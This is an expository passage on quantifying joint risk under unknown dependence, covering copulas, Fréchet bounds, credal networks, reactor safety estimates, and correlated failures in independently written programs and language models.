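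The families give different probabilities that all three factors occur together, but distinguishing 0.0059 from 0.0056 would take records of hundreds of thousands of comparable releases. An analyst without such records has to justify the choice of family by argument. For example, if a severe enough crisis would disable every safeguard at once, the Gaussian copula is the wrong choice.

### Copulas in the credit markets

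Banks made the Gaussian copula famous. A bank that holds a hundred loans needs to know how likely many of them are to default together, but it has few past cases of joint default to learn from. In *On Default Correlation*, a RiskMetrics Group working paper, David Li (2000) proposed treating the time until each borrower defaults as a random variable. He defined the correlation between two defaults as the correlation between the two survival times, and used a copula to join the separate distributions of survival times into one joint distribution. Li took the marginal distributions from market information such as the prices of risky bonds, so an analyst could build the model without a long record of defaults.

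The method suited the mortgage products described earlier, whose layers are called tranches. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains these products using the same numbers as the running example. A pool contains three one-dollar bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and the bank sells three tranches. The junior tranche defaults if any bond does, the middle one if at least two do, and the senior one only if all three do. If the bonds are independent, the tranches default with probabilities of 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

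The senior tranche thus carries an all-of risk and the junior tranche an any-of risk. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.265, the three probabilities become 24.6%, 4.8% and 0.59%. They still add up to 30%, because correlation moves risk between the tranches without changing the pool's expected losses. The senior tranche, which investors bought for its safety, becomes almost six times as likely to default.

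Coval and colleagues also simulated larger products, starting with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.20. A senior tranche covering 88% of each pool earned the top rating, AAA. They then combined the middle tranches of all 40 pools into a new pool and divided it into tranches. The new middle tranche also earned AAA, even though it consisted entirely of claims with the lowest investment-grade rating.

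This second product was very sensitive to the inputs. Raising the correlation within each original pool from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of its middle tranche by 25% and lowered that tranche's rating from AAA to C. Raising the default probability of the bonds from 5% to 10%, with the correlation unchanged, cut the payoff by 50%. By 2006, 55% of new products of this general type had other structured products as collateral, up from 2.6% in 1998.

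Some commentators blamed the formula for the losses of 2007 and 2008. *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009), an article in *Wired*, described how the model became so entrenched and profitable that people largely ignored warnings about its limitations.

In *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2013) and a companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2013), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears used documents and 114 interviews with market participants to study how banks developed and used these models. They found that the banks' modellers were not "model dopes" who uncritically accepted the models' output, and that some were highly critical of the Gaussian copula. Banks still used it for communication, risk control and especially setting bonuses. MacKenzie and Spears also discuss an earlier episode, in 2005, that market participants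 called the correlation crisis.

The evidence supports part of the popular account. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, and the rating agencies' standard software used versions of it. But the simulation by Coval and colleagues uses a simplified version of the same industry model, and its ratings collapse when only the inputs change. A copula with more tail dependence would not have corrected default probabilities that were too low. Coval and colleagues also point out that loans to riskier borrowers were recent, so there was little history for estimating default probabilities or correlations. The interviews also suggest that banks can keep using a model their own experts know is faulty if the organisation depends on it for other purposes.

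### Three ways to put copulas into a network

A single copula for all variables does not account for any conditional independence the analyst believes in, and it becomes hard to specify with twenty variables. Researchers have therefore combined copulas with Bayesian network graphs in at least three ways.

Dorota Kurowicka and Roger Cooke proposed the first in 2005, and Anca Hanea and others developed it further under the name non-parametric Bayesian networks. The analyst supplies a marginal distribution for each variable and a rank correlation for each arrow. Rank correlation here means the ordinary correlation between two variables' percentiles. If a variable has several parents, the analyst puts them in order. The first parent's arrow gets a plain rank correlation, and each later arrow gets one conditional on all the earlier parents.

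In the running example, release pressure could be a continuous variable with an arrow to each of the three factors. With a Gaussian copula and a rank correlation of 0.50 on each arrow, the probability that both factors in a pair occur is 0.020, and the probability that all three occur is 0.0060, almost the same as before. The rank correlation is between release pressure and the continuous variable behind each yes-or-no factor.

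The marginals stay exactly as specified, and each missing arrow represents a conditional independence, as in an ordinary network. Any combination of values between −1 and 1 on the arrows gives a valid joint distribution, so the analyst avoids the consistency problem of a full correlation matrix. The method requires a copula for which zero correlation implies independence, which rules out the t copula. Most applications use the Gaussian copula because it makes updating on new evidence fast, but it has no tail dependence. Conditional rank correlations are also hard to obtain from experts because they are unfamiliar.

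Gal Elidan introduced copula Bayesian networks in 2010. As Elidan (2012), in *Inference-less Density Estimation using Copula Bayesian Networks*, describes them, the analyst specifies the marginals and one local copula for each variable together with its parents. A copula's density at a set of percentiles measures how much more likely that combination is than it would be under independence. The joint density is then a product over all variables:

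f(x1, …, xn) = R1 × f(x1) × … × Rn × f(xn)

For each variable, R is the copula density of the variable and its parents, divided by the copula density of the parents alone. For a variable without parents, R is 1.

The graph's conditional independences hold by construction. The marginals also stay as specified if each variable has at most one parent, but they can change if a variable has two, so Elidan's statement that the product defines a valid joint copula does not hold in general. Suppose a variable has two parents with no arrow between them, and its local copula is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of the three variables. The parents are then correlated in the local copula but independent in the graph. As a result, the child's normal variable has a variance of 8/9 instead of 1, and an event that should have probability 0.10 has probability 0.087. The analyst can prevent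 this by choosing local copulas that match the graph's relationship between the parents.

Copula Bayesian networks are designed for learning from data. The simplest version needs only one correlation for each variable, however many parents that variable has, and an algorithm can estimate each local copula separately once the marginals are known. Elidan extended this to incomplete data with an approximation that avoids the usual, much slower step of inferring the missing values.

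The third approach splits the local copulas into smaller ones. In *Pair-copula Bayesian networks*, Bauer and Czado (2012) assign a copula for two variables to each arrow. For a variable X with parents A and B, in that order, the conditional density is

f(x | a, b) = f(x) × c₁(F(x), F(a)) × c₂(F(x | a), F(b | a))

The first copula density, c₁, joins X to A. The second, c₂, joins X to B after both have been converted to percentiles conditional on A. If every conditional percentile is calculated correctly, the marginals are exact and missing arrows again mean conditional independence.

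Bauer and Czado use the same decomposition as Kurowicka and Cooke, but they estimate the copulas and the graph from data, while Kurowicka and Cooke concentrated on non-parametric methods and expert judgement. Each arrow can have its own copula family, so an analyst could use a Gumbel copula where two failures tend to become extreme together and a Gaussian one elsewhere. However, the analyst has to choose a family and at least one parameter for every arrow, as well as an order for the parents. Analysts usually also assume that the second copula has the same shape whatever the value of A, and some of the conditional percentiles may require numerical integration.

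| Kind of network | What the analyst specifies | Are the marginals exact? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-parametric | Marginals and a rank correlation per arrow | Yes | Conditional rank correlations are hard to judge; usually no tail dependence |
| Copula Bayesian | Marginals and a local copula per variable with parents | With one parent, yes; with several, only if the local copulas agree with the graph | Needs data; one copula family has to fit a variable and all its parents |
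| Pair-copula | Marginals and a two-variable copula per arrow | Yes | A family and a parameter for every arrow; heavier computation |

All three approaches reduce the number of values a modeller must specify. In an ordinary table, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, while a non-parametric network needs one marginal and ten rank correlations. This reduction comes from excluding many possible interactions. For example, an ordinary table can represent a rule that harm occurs only if three factors are all present, but three correlations can't. A modeller would have to add this rule separately.

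The graph's independences also apply to the continuous variables, and they hold only approximately once these are converted to yes-or-no events. Suppose the severity of a staff shortage has a normal correlation of 0.6 with both missed capabilities and safeguard failures, and these two are independent given the exact severity. The model records only whether each of the three variables passes a threshold, which each does in 10% of releases. Among releases with a recorded shortage, missed capabilities and safeguard failures each occur 39% of the time, so they would occur together in 15% of these releases if they were independent. They occur together in about 17%, because some recorded shortages are worse than others, and worse shortages make both failures more likely.

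### A weather model with measured dependence

A recent application of these networks, in weather modelling, had plenty of data. Weather models calculate the temperature of the ground and of the air about twelve metres up, then interpolate to estimate the temperature at two metres. On calm winter nights, the air near the ground can become much colder than the standard interpolation formula predicts. Mack and colleagues replaced the formula with a small copula network in which the ground and air temperatures are the parents of the two-metre temperature. They built it from pair copulas and trained it on measurements from a mountain valley in southern Norway.

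The copula that best fit the temperatures at two and ten metres had more tail dependence for high values than for low ones. Unusual warmth at one height was a better predictor of the temperature at the other than unusual cold was. A Gaussian copula has the same dependence in both tails, so it could not have represented this difference.

The researchers then applied the network to a Scandinavian weather model's output for a cold period in January 2024 and compared the results with weather station measurements. The standard formula was on average 5.9 degrees too warm, while the copula network was 0.4 degrees too cold. The typical size of the errors (the root mean square error) fell less, from 8.3 degrees with the formula to 6.3 with the network. Part of the improvement may not come from the copulas, because the researchers fitted the marginal distribution of the two-metre temperature to station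 measurements from the previous time step, which the standard formula does not use.

A separate test at the Norwegian site showed that the copula network's accuracy depended on its marginals. With a flexible marginal distribution, the network had no systematic error. When Mack and colleagues used a normal distribution instead, which fitted the extremes badly, the estimates became too cold in some conditions and slightly too warm in others. The network's January forecasts were also too cold along the coast, where it had no training data.

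## What can be concluded when the dependence is unknown?

Adding a hidden common cause or a copula requires an analyst to specify how the factors depend on one another. An analyst with no basis for doing so can still bound the joint probability using the marginal probabilities. The Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest joint probabilities compatible with given marginals. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) recommends them as a replacement for unjustified independence assumptions. In 1854, George Boole already knew the bounds for two events occurring together. In 1935, Maurice Fréchet proved that no narrower bounds are possible without information about the dependence.

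### Deriving the bounds

All the factors can't occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs, so an all-of risk is at most the smallest marginal probability. For the lower bound, consider the cases in which some factor is absent. Factor i is absent with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the probability that at least one of n factors is absent is at most the sum of these numbers. In all other cases every factor occurs, which gives

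max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

An any-of risk is at least the largest marginal probability, because the most common factor is enough by itself. It is at most the sum of the marginals, which counts a case twice if two factors occur in it:

max(p1, …, pn) ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn)

In the running example, the probability that all three factors occur is therefore between 0 and 0.10, and the probability that at least one occurs is between 0.10 and 0.30.

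These limits can be reached, as an example with 1,000 releases and 100 failures of each kind shows. If the same 100 releases have all three failures, the probability of all three and the probability of at least one are both 0.10. If each kind of failure occurs in a different 100 releases, no release has all three and 300 have at least one, so the probabilities are 0 and 0.30. Both arrangements are consistent with the marginal probabilities, so any narrower range would exclude a possible case.

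The lower bound on the probability that several events all occur is above zero when the events are likely enough. If each of the three safety measures works in 90% of releases, all three work in at least 70%, however their failures are related.

For a developer who wants a guarantee, adding a fourth safeguard that also fails 10% of the time doesn't strengthen it, because the upper bound stays at 0.10. Improving one of the existing safeguards until it fails only once in 1,000 releases lowers the bound to 0.001, even if the others don't improve.

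### How knowledge narrows the range

Analysts often know something about the dependence without knowing its strength. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories, which might make it reasonable to rule out negative dependence. If it is ruled out, two factors that each have probability 0.10 occur together with probability between 0.01 and 0.10. With three such factors, the analyst has to assume positive orthant dependence, as defined earlier. This raises the lower bound on the probability that all three occur to 0.001 and reduces the upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs to 0.271.

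Information about pairs narrows the range from above. All three factors can't occur together more often than any two of them do.

| What the analyst knows, besides the marginals | All three factors | At least one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| No negative dependence | 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.271 |
| Each pair occurs together with probability 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
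| Each pair has probability 0.02, and no negative dependence | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.241 to 0.26 |
| Each pair has probability 0.02, because of a hidden cause that affects all three equally | 0.0040 to 0.0129 | 0.244 to 0.253 |

Knowing how often only two of the pairs occur together can also raise the lower bound. Suppose safeguard failures coincide with missed capabilities in 6% of releases and with late responses in 7%. Safeguards fail in only 10% of releases, so all three factors must occur together in at least 3%. The probability of all three is then between 0.03 and 0.06, and the factors cannot be independent.

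### Bounds by linear programming

A linear programme finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Boole had studied how the probabilities of some events limit the probabilities of others, and the logician Theodore Hailperin showed in the 1960s that this problem is a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities of the complete combinations of events. They can't be negative, they add up to 1, and each piece of knowledge adds a constraint.

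Three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, but the running example treats the factors alike, so the analyst can work with just the number that occur. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities that none, exactly one, exactly two and all three occur. The marginals imply that

a + b + c + d = 1

b + 2c + 3d = 0.30

The second equation gives the expected number of failures per release. d is largest when b and c are zero, which gives d = 0.10. The probability of at least one failure, b + c + d, is highest when every failure occurs alone, which gives b = 0.30. If each pair of failures occurs together with probability 0.02, this adds a third equation, c + 3d = 0.06, and d can't exceed 0.02.

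If the constraints differ between factors, the analyst needs all eight unknowns, but a computer still solves the programme almost instantly. Solving it also reveals whether the experts' answers are inconsistent, because then no set of probabilities satisfies every constraint. With twenty factors, there are more than a million unknowns in general, but only 21 if the constraints and the question treat all factors alike.

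Applying the Fréchet formulas one step at a time in larger models can make the range too wide. Suppose harm requires a missed capability, which has probability 0.10, together with either a safeguard failure or a late response. An analyst might bound "missed capability and safeguard failure" at 0.10, bound "missed capability and late response" at 0.10, and add them to get 0.20. The correct upper bound is 0.10, because harm never occurs without a missed capability. The stepwise calculation treats the missed capability in each combination as a separate event.

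Ferson and colleagues describe a similar problem with uncertain marginal probabilities. Suppose two independent factors have probabilities p and q, each between 0.05 and 0.20. The probability that at least one occurs is p + q − pq. Calculating each term's range separately gives 0.06 to 0.3975, which is too wide because it allows p to be low in one term and high in another. Rewriting the expression as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where each probability appears once, gives the correct range of 0.0975 to 0.36.

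### Comparing the range with a decision threshold

An analyst can use the bounds to test whether a conclusion depends on the independence assumption. If both bounds lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the decision is the same whatever the dependence.

Suppose a regulator permits a release only if the probability that all three factors occur is at most 0.15. The highest possible value is 0.10, so the release passes under every form of dependence. If the limit is 0.002, the release passes if the factors are independent, which gives 0.001, but it could fail if they are dependent, because the probability can be as high as 0.10. The analyst then has to learn more about the dependence or report that the result is undetermined. For example, knowing that the last row of the table above applies would be enough to reject the release, because the lowest value in that row, 0.0040, exceeds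 the limit.

The same test works for any-of risks, where one failure is enough, and assuming independence can make a regulator too strict. If the limit on the probability of at least one failure were 0.25, the release would fail under independence, which gives 0.271, but it could pass if the factors were positively correlated.

When the range doesn't settle the question, the analyst can calculate how much dependence it would take to change the answer. This requires choosing a family of joint distributions and varying the strength of the dependence within it. The table below shows the results for a Gaussian copula with the same correlation between every pair of normal variables.

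| Normal correlation | Second factor, given the first | All three factors | At least one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.271 |
| 0.085 | 0.13 | 0.0020 | 0.264 |
| 0.265 | 0.20 | 0.0059 | 0.246 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.0156 | 0.218 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.041 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A sensitivity curve plots the risk against the correlation and crosses the limit at the break-even correlation. For a limit of 0.002, this is about 0.085. At that correlation, a missed capability raises the probability of a safeguard failure from 10% to about 13%. Few experts could honestly say they know the increase is smaller, so the result under independence gives little reason to think that the release meets the limit.

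Researchers use similar curves to study treatment effects when unobserved common causes may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Balgi, Peña and Daoud (2022), in *ρ-GNF*, represent this influence with a Gaussian copula, plot the estimated effect against the copula's correlation, and find the correlation at which the effect is zero. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2025), in *Copula-Based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, develop a method for several simultaneous treatments, including ways to calibrate the strength of the unobserved influence.

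The break-even point depends on the model family. In the common shock model, one manager sometimes controls all three safety measures. If this happens in just 1% of releases, the all-of risk reaches 0.002, and the probability of a safeguard failure after a missed capability is only 10.9%. A 1% shared cause is at the low end of what nuclear engineers expect, even for well-designed backup equipment.

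An analyst also cannot directly compare correlations from different models. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and set the correlation to 0.2 in two ways. If 0.2 is the ordinary correlation between the events, they occur together with probability 0.101. If it is the parameter of a Frank copula, another common family, the probability is 0.0695. Stating the break-even point as a conditional probability, such as 13%, avoids this confusion and gives the expert something concrete to judge.

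### Bounds for quantities

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding extended this reasoning from events to quantities in 1940. For two quantities with known distributions, the expected product is highest if they rise and fall together, and lowest if one rises as the other falls. In the earlier example of attempted attacks and their success rate, the expected number of successes was 50.5 when the two high values occurred together, and 10 when each high value occurred with the other quantity's low value. No dependence between those two quantities can put the expected number outside this range.

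To see why, take two cases in which the first quantity is x1 or x2 and the second is y1 or y2, with x2 greater than x1 and y2 greater than y1. Pairing high with high instead of high with low changes the sum of the products by

(x1y1 + x2y2) − (x1y2 + x2y1) = (x2 − x1)(y2 − y1)

This is positive, so any swap that puts the two quantities in the same order raises the average product. For three or more quantities that can't be negative, the expected product is still highest when they all rise together. The lowest expected product is harder to find, because three quantities can't each move in the opposite direction to the other two.

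A regulator may care less about the expected damage from two risks than about the probability that the total exceeds some level. Suppose the damage from each risk is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and $100 million. The probability that the total reaches $150 million is 12.5% if the risks are independent and 25% if they always rise and fall together. It can be as high as 50% if, in half of all cases, both amounts exceed $50 million and add up to exactly $150 million, such as $90 million and $60 million. Perfect positive dependence is therefore not always the worst case. The lowest possible probability is zero, since the two amounts could always add up to $100 million.

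G. D. Makarov derived bounds of this kind for the sum of two random variables in 1981, answering a question posed by Andrey Kolmogorov. Probability bounds analysis applies such bounds throughout a calculation. It represents an uncertain quantity by a probability box, or p-box, which gives, for each value x, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the quantity is at most x. An analyst can add or multiply p-boxes under independence, perfect dependence or no assumption about dependence, and the result is another p-box.

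Ferson and colleagues point out that dependence usually doesn't affect the bounds when one of two inputs is known only as an interval. For example, suppose there will be 100 or 1,000 attempted attacks with equal probability, and we know only that the success rate lies between 0.01 and 0.10. The expected number of successes lies between 5.5 and 55, whether or not we assume independence. They also warn that a correlation coefficient alone gives little information about how two quantities are related, so measuring it may narrow the bounds only slightly.

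With more than two quantities, there is usually no simple formula for the worst case. Giovanni Puccetti and Ludger Rüschendorf introduced a numerical method, the rearrangement algorithm, in 2012. Suppose three risks cause losses of 0, 1 or 5, of 0, 2 or 4, and of 0, 2 or 3, with each value equally likely. The analyst writes the values in three columns, with one row per scenario:

| Scenario | If losses rise together | After reordering the first column | After reordering the third column |
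|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 |

At each step, the algorithm reorders one column so that its largest values fall where the other losses are smallest, and it stops when no column needs to change. In the final arrangement, the total reaches 5 in every scenario, compared with two scenarios out of three when the losses rise together. To study rare disasters, an analyst applies the algorithm only to the worst part of each distribution, such as the worst 1%. The algorithm handles hundreds of quantities quickly, but it doesn't always find the true extreme.

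### Credal networks

Linear programmes can't directly include most conditional independences, because these set one unknown probability equal to a product of others. A credal network can include them. It is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of probabilities, often intervals, instead of single numbers. The analyst keeps the independences that the graph implies and finds the lowest and highest results over all admissible tables.

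Suppose an analyst believes that release pressure explains the dependence in the running example but is unsure of the numbers. She thinks that pressure is strong in 10% to 30% of releases, and that each factor has a probability of 0.20 to 0.40 under strong pressure and 0.02 to 0.08 otherwise. The probability that all three factors occur then ranges from 0.0008, with every number at its minimum, to 0.0196, with every number at its maximum. If she also fixes each marginal probability at 0.10, the range narrows to between 0.0018 and 0.0135. This is much narrower than the Fréchet range of 0 to 0.10, but it still contains the limit of 0.002.

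It is obvious here which end of each interval to use, but in general raising one probability may raise or lower the result depending on the others. If every entry varies separately within an interval, the highest and lowest results occur at combinations of endpoints. This network has seven uncertain entries, which give 128 combinations, but with twenty factors it would have 41 entries and more than two trillion combinations. Better algorithms avoid checking them all, but exact calculation remains hard in general, even on some simple graphs where it is fast for ordinary Bayesian networks. An important exception is a network of yes-or-no variables with at most one path between any two of them. The pressure network does not qualify, because three paths connect pressure to harm.

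Using a credal network doesn't correct for missing arrows. Suppose the three factors have no common parent and each has a probability between 0.05 and 0.20. The network implies independence, so the probability that all three are present is between 0.000125 and 0.008. Without that assumption, the range is 0 to 0.20. An analyst who is unsure about the dependence has to add the arrows and allow wide intervals for the new conditional probabilities as well as the marginal ones.

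### The Reactor Safety Study's square root

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a famous attempt to turn bounds into a single number, estimated the risk of accidents at US nuclear power plants. Part of an appendix covers bounding techniques for common failures. According to the NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine directed it over three years at a cost of $3 million. Critics attacked the 1975 study's calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

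The study's team estimated the probability of a joint failure from two models, one meant to be too low and one meant to be too high. They multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gives the geometric mean. If the models for the running example are independence and full dependence, the estimate is

√(0.001 × 0.10) = 0.01

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) examined how the team had used this method for three adjacent control rods, which are used to shut down a reactor. In the lower model, the rods fail independently, which gave a probability of 10⁻¹² that all three fail. In the upper model, all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gave 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean was 10⁻⁹.

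The review group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the upper bound was as far above the truth as the lower bound was below it. The team had justified the square root by assuming a lognormal distribution, but the reviewers found no basis for that either. With a normal distribution, the estimate would have been close to 10⁻⁶, almost a thousand times higher.

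Another problem is that an analyst could make the estimate as low as she liked by adding safeguards, even if a single event could disable them all. In the running example, each additional factor with probability 0.10 divides the independent estimate by 10 and leaves the fully dependent one unchanged, so it divides the geometric mean by about 3.2. With ten factors, the geometric mean is roughly three in a million.

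The reviewers preferred an estimate based on experience. During a test, inspectors had found the shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany inoperable, and the NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If such a fault lasted two weeks before monthly testing revealed it, the system would fail about six times in 100,000 demands, a rate four to five times the study's estimate. Where data were lacking, Lewis and colleagues recommended reporting bounds instead of a single number and carrying the uncertainty through the rest of the calculation.

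The Lewis Committee found errors in both directions in the Reactor Safety Study and couldn't tell which were larger, so it did not conclude that the study had underestimated the overall risk. It was certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defended the study's risk estimates, arguing that they were probably too high and, if too low, by a factor of less than four.

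### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Lewis and colleagues added that bounds must not be too wide to be useful, and dismissed the independent model of the control rods for this reason. Balgi and colleagues similarly complain that assumption-free bounds on treatment effects are often too wide to show whether a treatment helps or harms.

The objection is stronger for all-of risks than for any-of risks. In the running example, the any-of risk can vary by a factor of three, which may be precise enough for many decisions, but the all-of risk can be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. A regulator choosing between two releases that both have this range cannot tell from the bounds which is safer.

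The marginal probabilities alone don't support a narrower estimate, because they are compatible with every value in the range. An analyst who reports 0.001 has added an assumption. The useful response is to look for information that narrows the range, such as whether one event could cause all the failures, and then check whether the remaining range still contains the decision threshold.

In *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan used linear programming to bound the share of US lung cancer deaths due to poorly understood environmental causes. Because separate estimates for each cause can add up to more deaths than occur, the researchers started from the total number of deaths, assigned shares to smoking, radon and asbestos, and calculated how much could be left for everything else. They assumed that smoking accounted for between 70% and 95% of the deaths,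 and obtained an upper bound of 3.2% for the remaining environmental causes.

In *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2004) objected that nobody had defined these input bounds. He asked why the lower limit for smoking was 70% and not 67% or 75%, and how certain the researchers were that the true share exceeded it. He suspected they chose 70% largely because it is a round number. He also criticised them for assuming that exposures to smoking, radon and asbestos are independent, since unhealthy behaviours and environments tend to occur together. In his view, a sound bounding analysis takes so much work that one might as well do a full probabilistic analysis, which would show how likely different values are and depend less on the exact endpoints.

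Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004), in *Response to Sander Greenland’s Critique of Bounding Analysis*, replied that they intended the method only for cases where the data can't support a standard risk assessment. They defined a bound as the highest or lowest value an expert believes possible, not the end of a confidence interval. They accepted that experts can be biased and overconfident, but argued that informed judgement is often the best alternative when direct evidence is lacking. They also dropped one of the restrictions Greenland had criticised, on interactions between three or more causes, after their first expert interview showed that they didn't need it.

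Greenland's question about the inputs also applies to the running example, because the Fréchet bounds are certain only if the marginal probabilities are correct. If each marginal could be as high as 0.20, the upper bound on the probability that all three factors are present also rises to 0.20, and the release no longer passes a limit of 0.15 under every form of dependence. His criticism is weaker against the treatment of dependence itself, because the bounds follow from the marginals and don't require an expert to choose endpoints for the dependence.

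The full probabilistic analysis that Greenland prefers requires a probability for each possible strength of dependence. Suppose an analyst considers Gaussian correlations of 0, 0.265 and 0.50 equally likely. The average all-of risk is then 0.0075, which a decision-maker can compare directly with other risks. But if the analyst replaces 0.50 with 0.80, the average more than doubles, to 0.016. The average can therefore be as sensitive to an arbitrary endpoint as the bounding analysis he criticised. In the first calculation, about 70% of the average comes from the highest correlation, so the analyst most needs to justify that value.

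## What is known about how strongly AI risk factors move together?

No AI developer has published figures on how often its tests, safeguards and incident response fail together. An analyst who has to justify an estimate of how strongly these failures depend on each other must therefore borrow evidence from similar systems or ask experts. The most careful early measurement of this kind of dependence was made on ordinary computer programs.

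### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Engineers already ran pairs of such programs in the Airbus A310's wing controls and in Swedish railway signalling. The expected gain in reliability depended on the two programs rarely failing together.

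Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

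Six of the programs never failed, and the worst one succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The published counts also show that the error from assuming independence grows with the number of programs considered together. Pairs of programs failed on the same input 4,550 times, counting every pair within larger groups, which is 36 times as often as independence predicts. Groups of three did so 3,213 times, about 7,000 times as often as predicted. The average correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.02, but such a weak correlation could have this effect because an average program failed on just 0.07% of inputs.

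Using several programs still helped. If we draw three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them fail on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for an average single program. A majority vote among three programs thus reduces failures about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Programs written at different universities also failed together, and all 323 failures of one Virginia program coincided with failures of one California program. Knight and Leveson suggested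 that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

They also warned that the result might not extend beyond this one application. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work.

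Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however large, can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical software. For example, an engineer would need about three billion runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs.

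Cost used to limit interest in N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models produce code cheaply. Whether these versions fail together depends partly on whether different language models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

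Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
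| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement exceeded the random baseline for 97.5% of model pairs on Helm and for every pair on Hugging Face. The researchers then used a regression to find which shared features predict agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

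Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Choosing strong models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that their errors differ. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. They also report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These studies tested only older models, but the trend suggests that current ones may be even more alike.

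Comparing with the random baseline probably overstates how much of the agreement comes from the models themselves, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75% of mistaken models chose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, pairs would agree 59% of the time, even if each model chose independently. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two accurate models may both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Whether the cause lies in the questions or the models may not matter to an analyst interested in joint failure, but it affects whether switching to another model would help.

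How often two models agree when both are wrong is also different from how often both are wrong. Suppose one model checks another's answers and rejects any that differ from its own. If the checker is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the other model, and picks among three wrong options at random, it accepts about 7% (0.20 × 1/3) of the other model's wrong answers. If it is wrong on half of the questions the other model gets wrong, and the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 30% (0.50 × 0.60). The agreement rate measures only the 60%, not how often the checker is wrong when the other model is.

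Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured joint failures directly in their 2026 work on AI agents, but between copies of one model.

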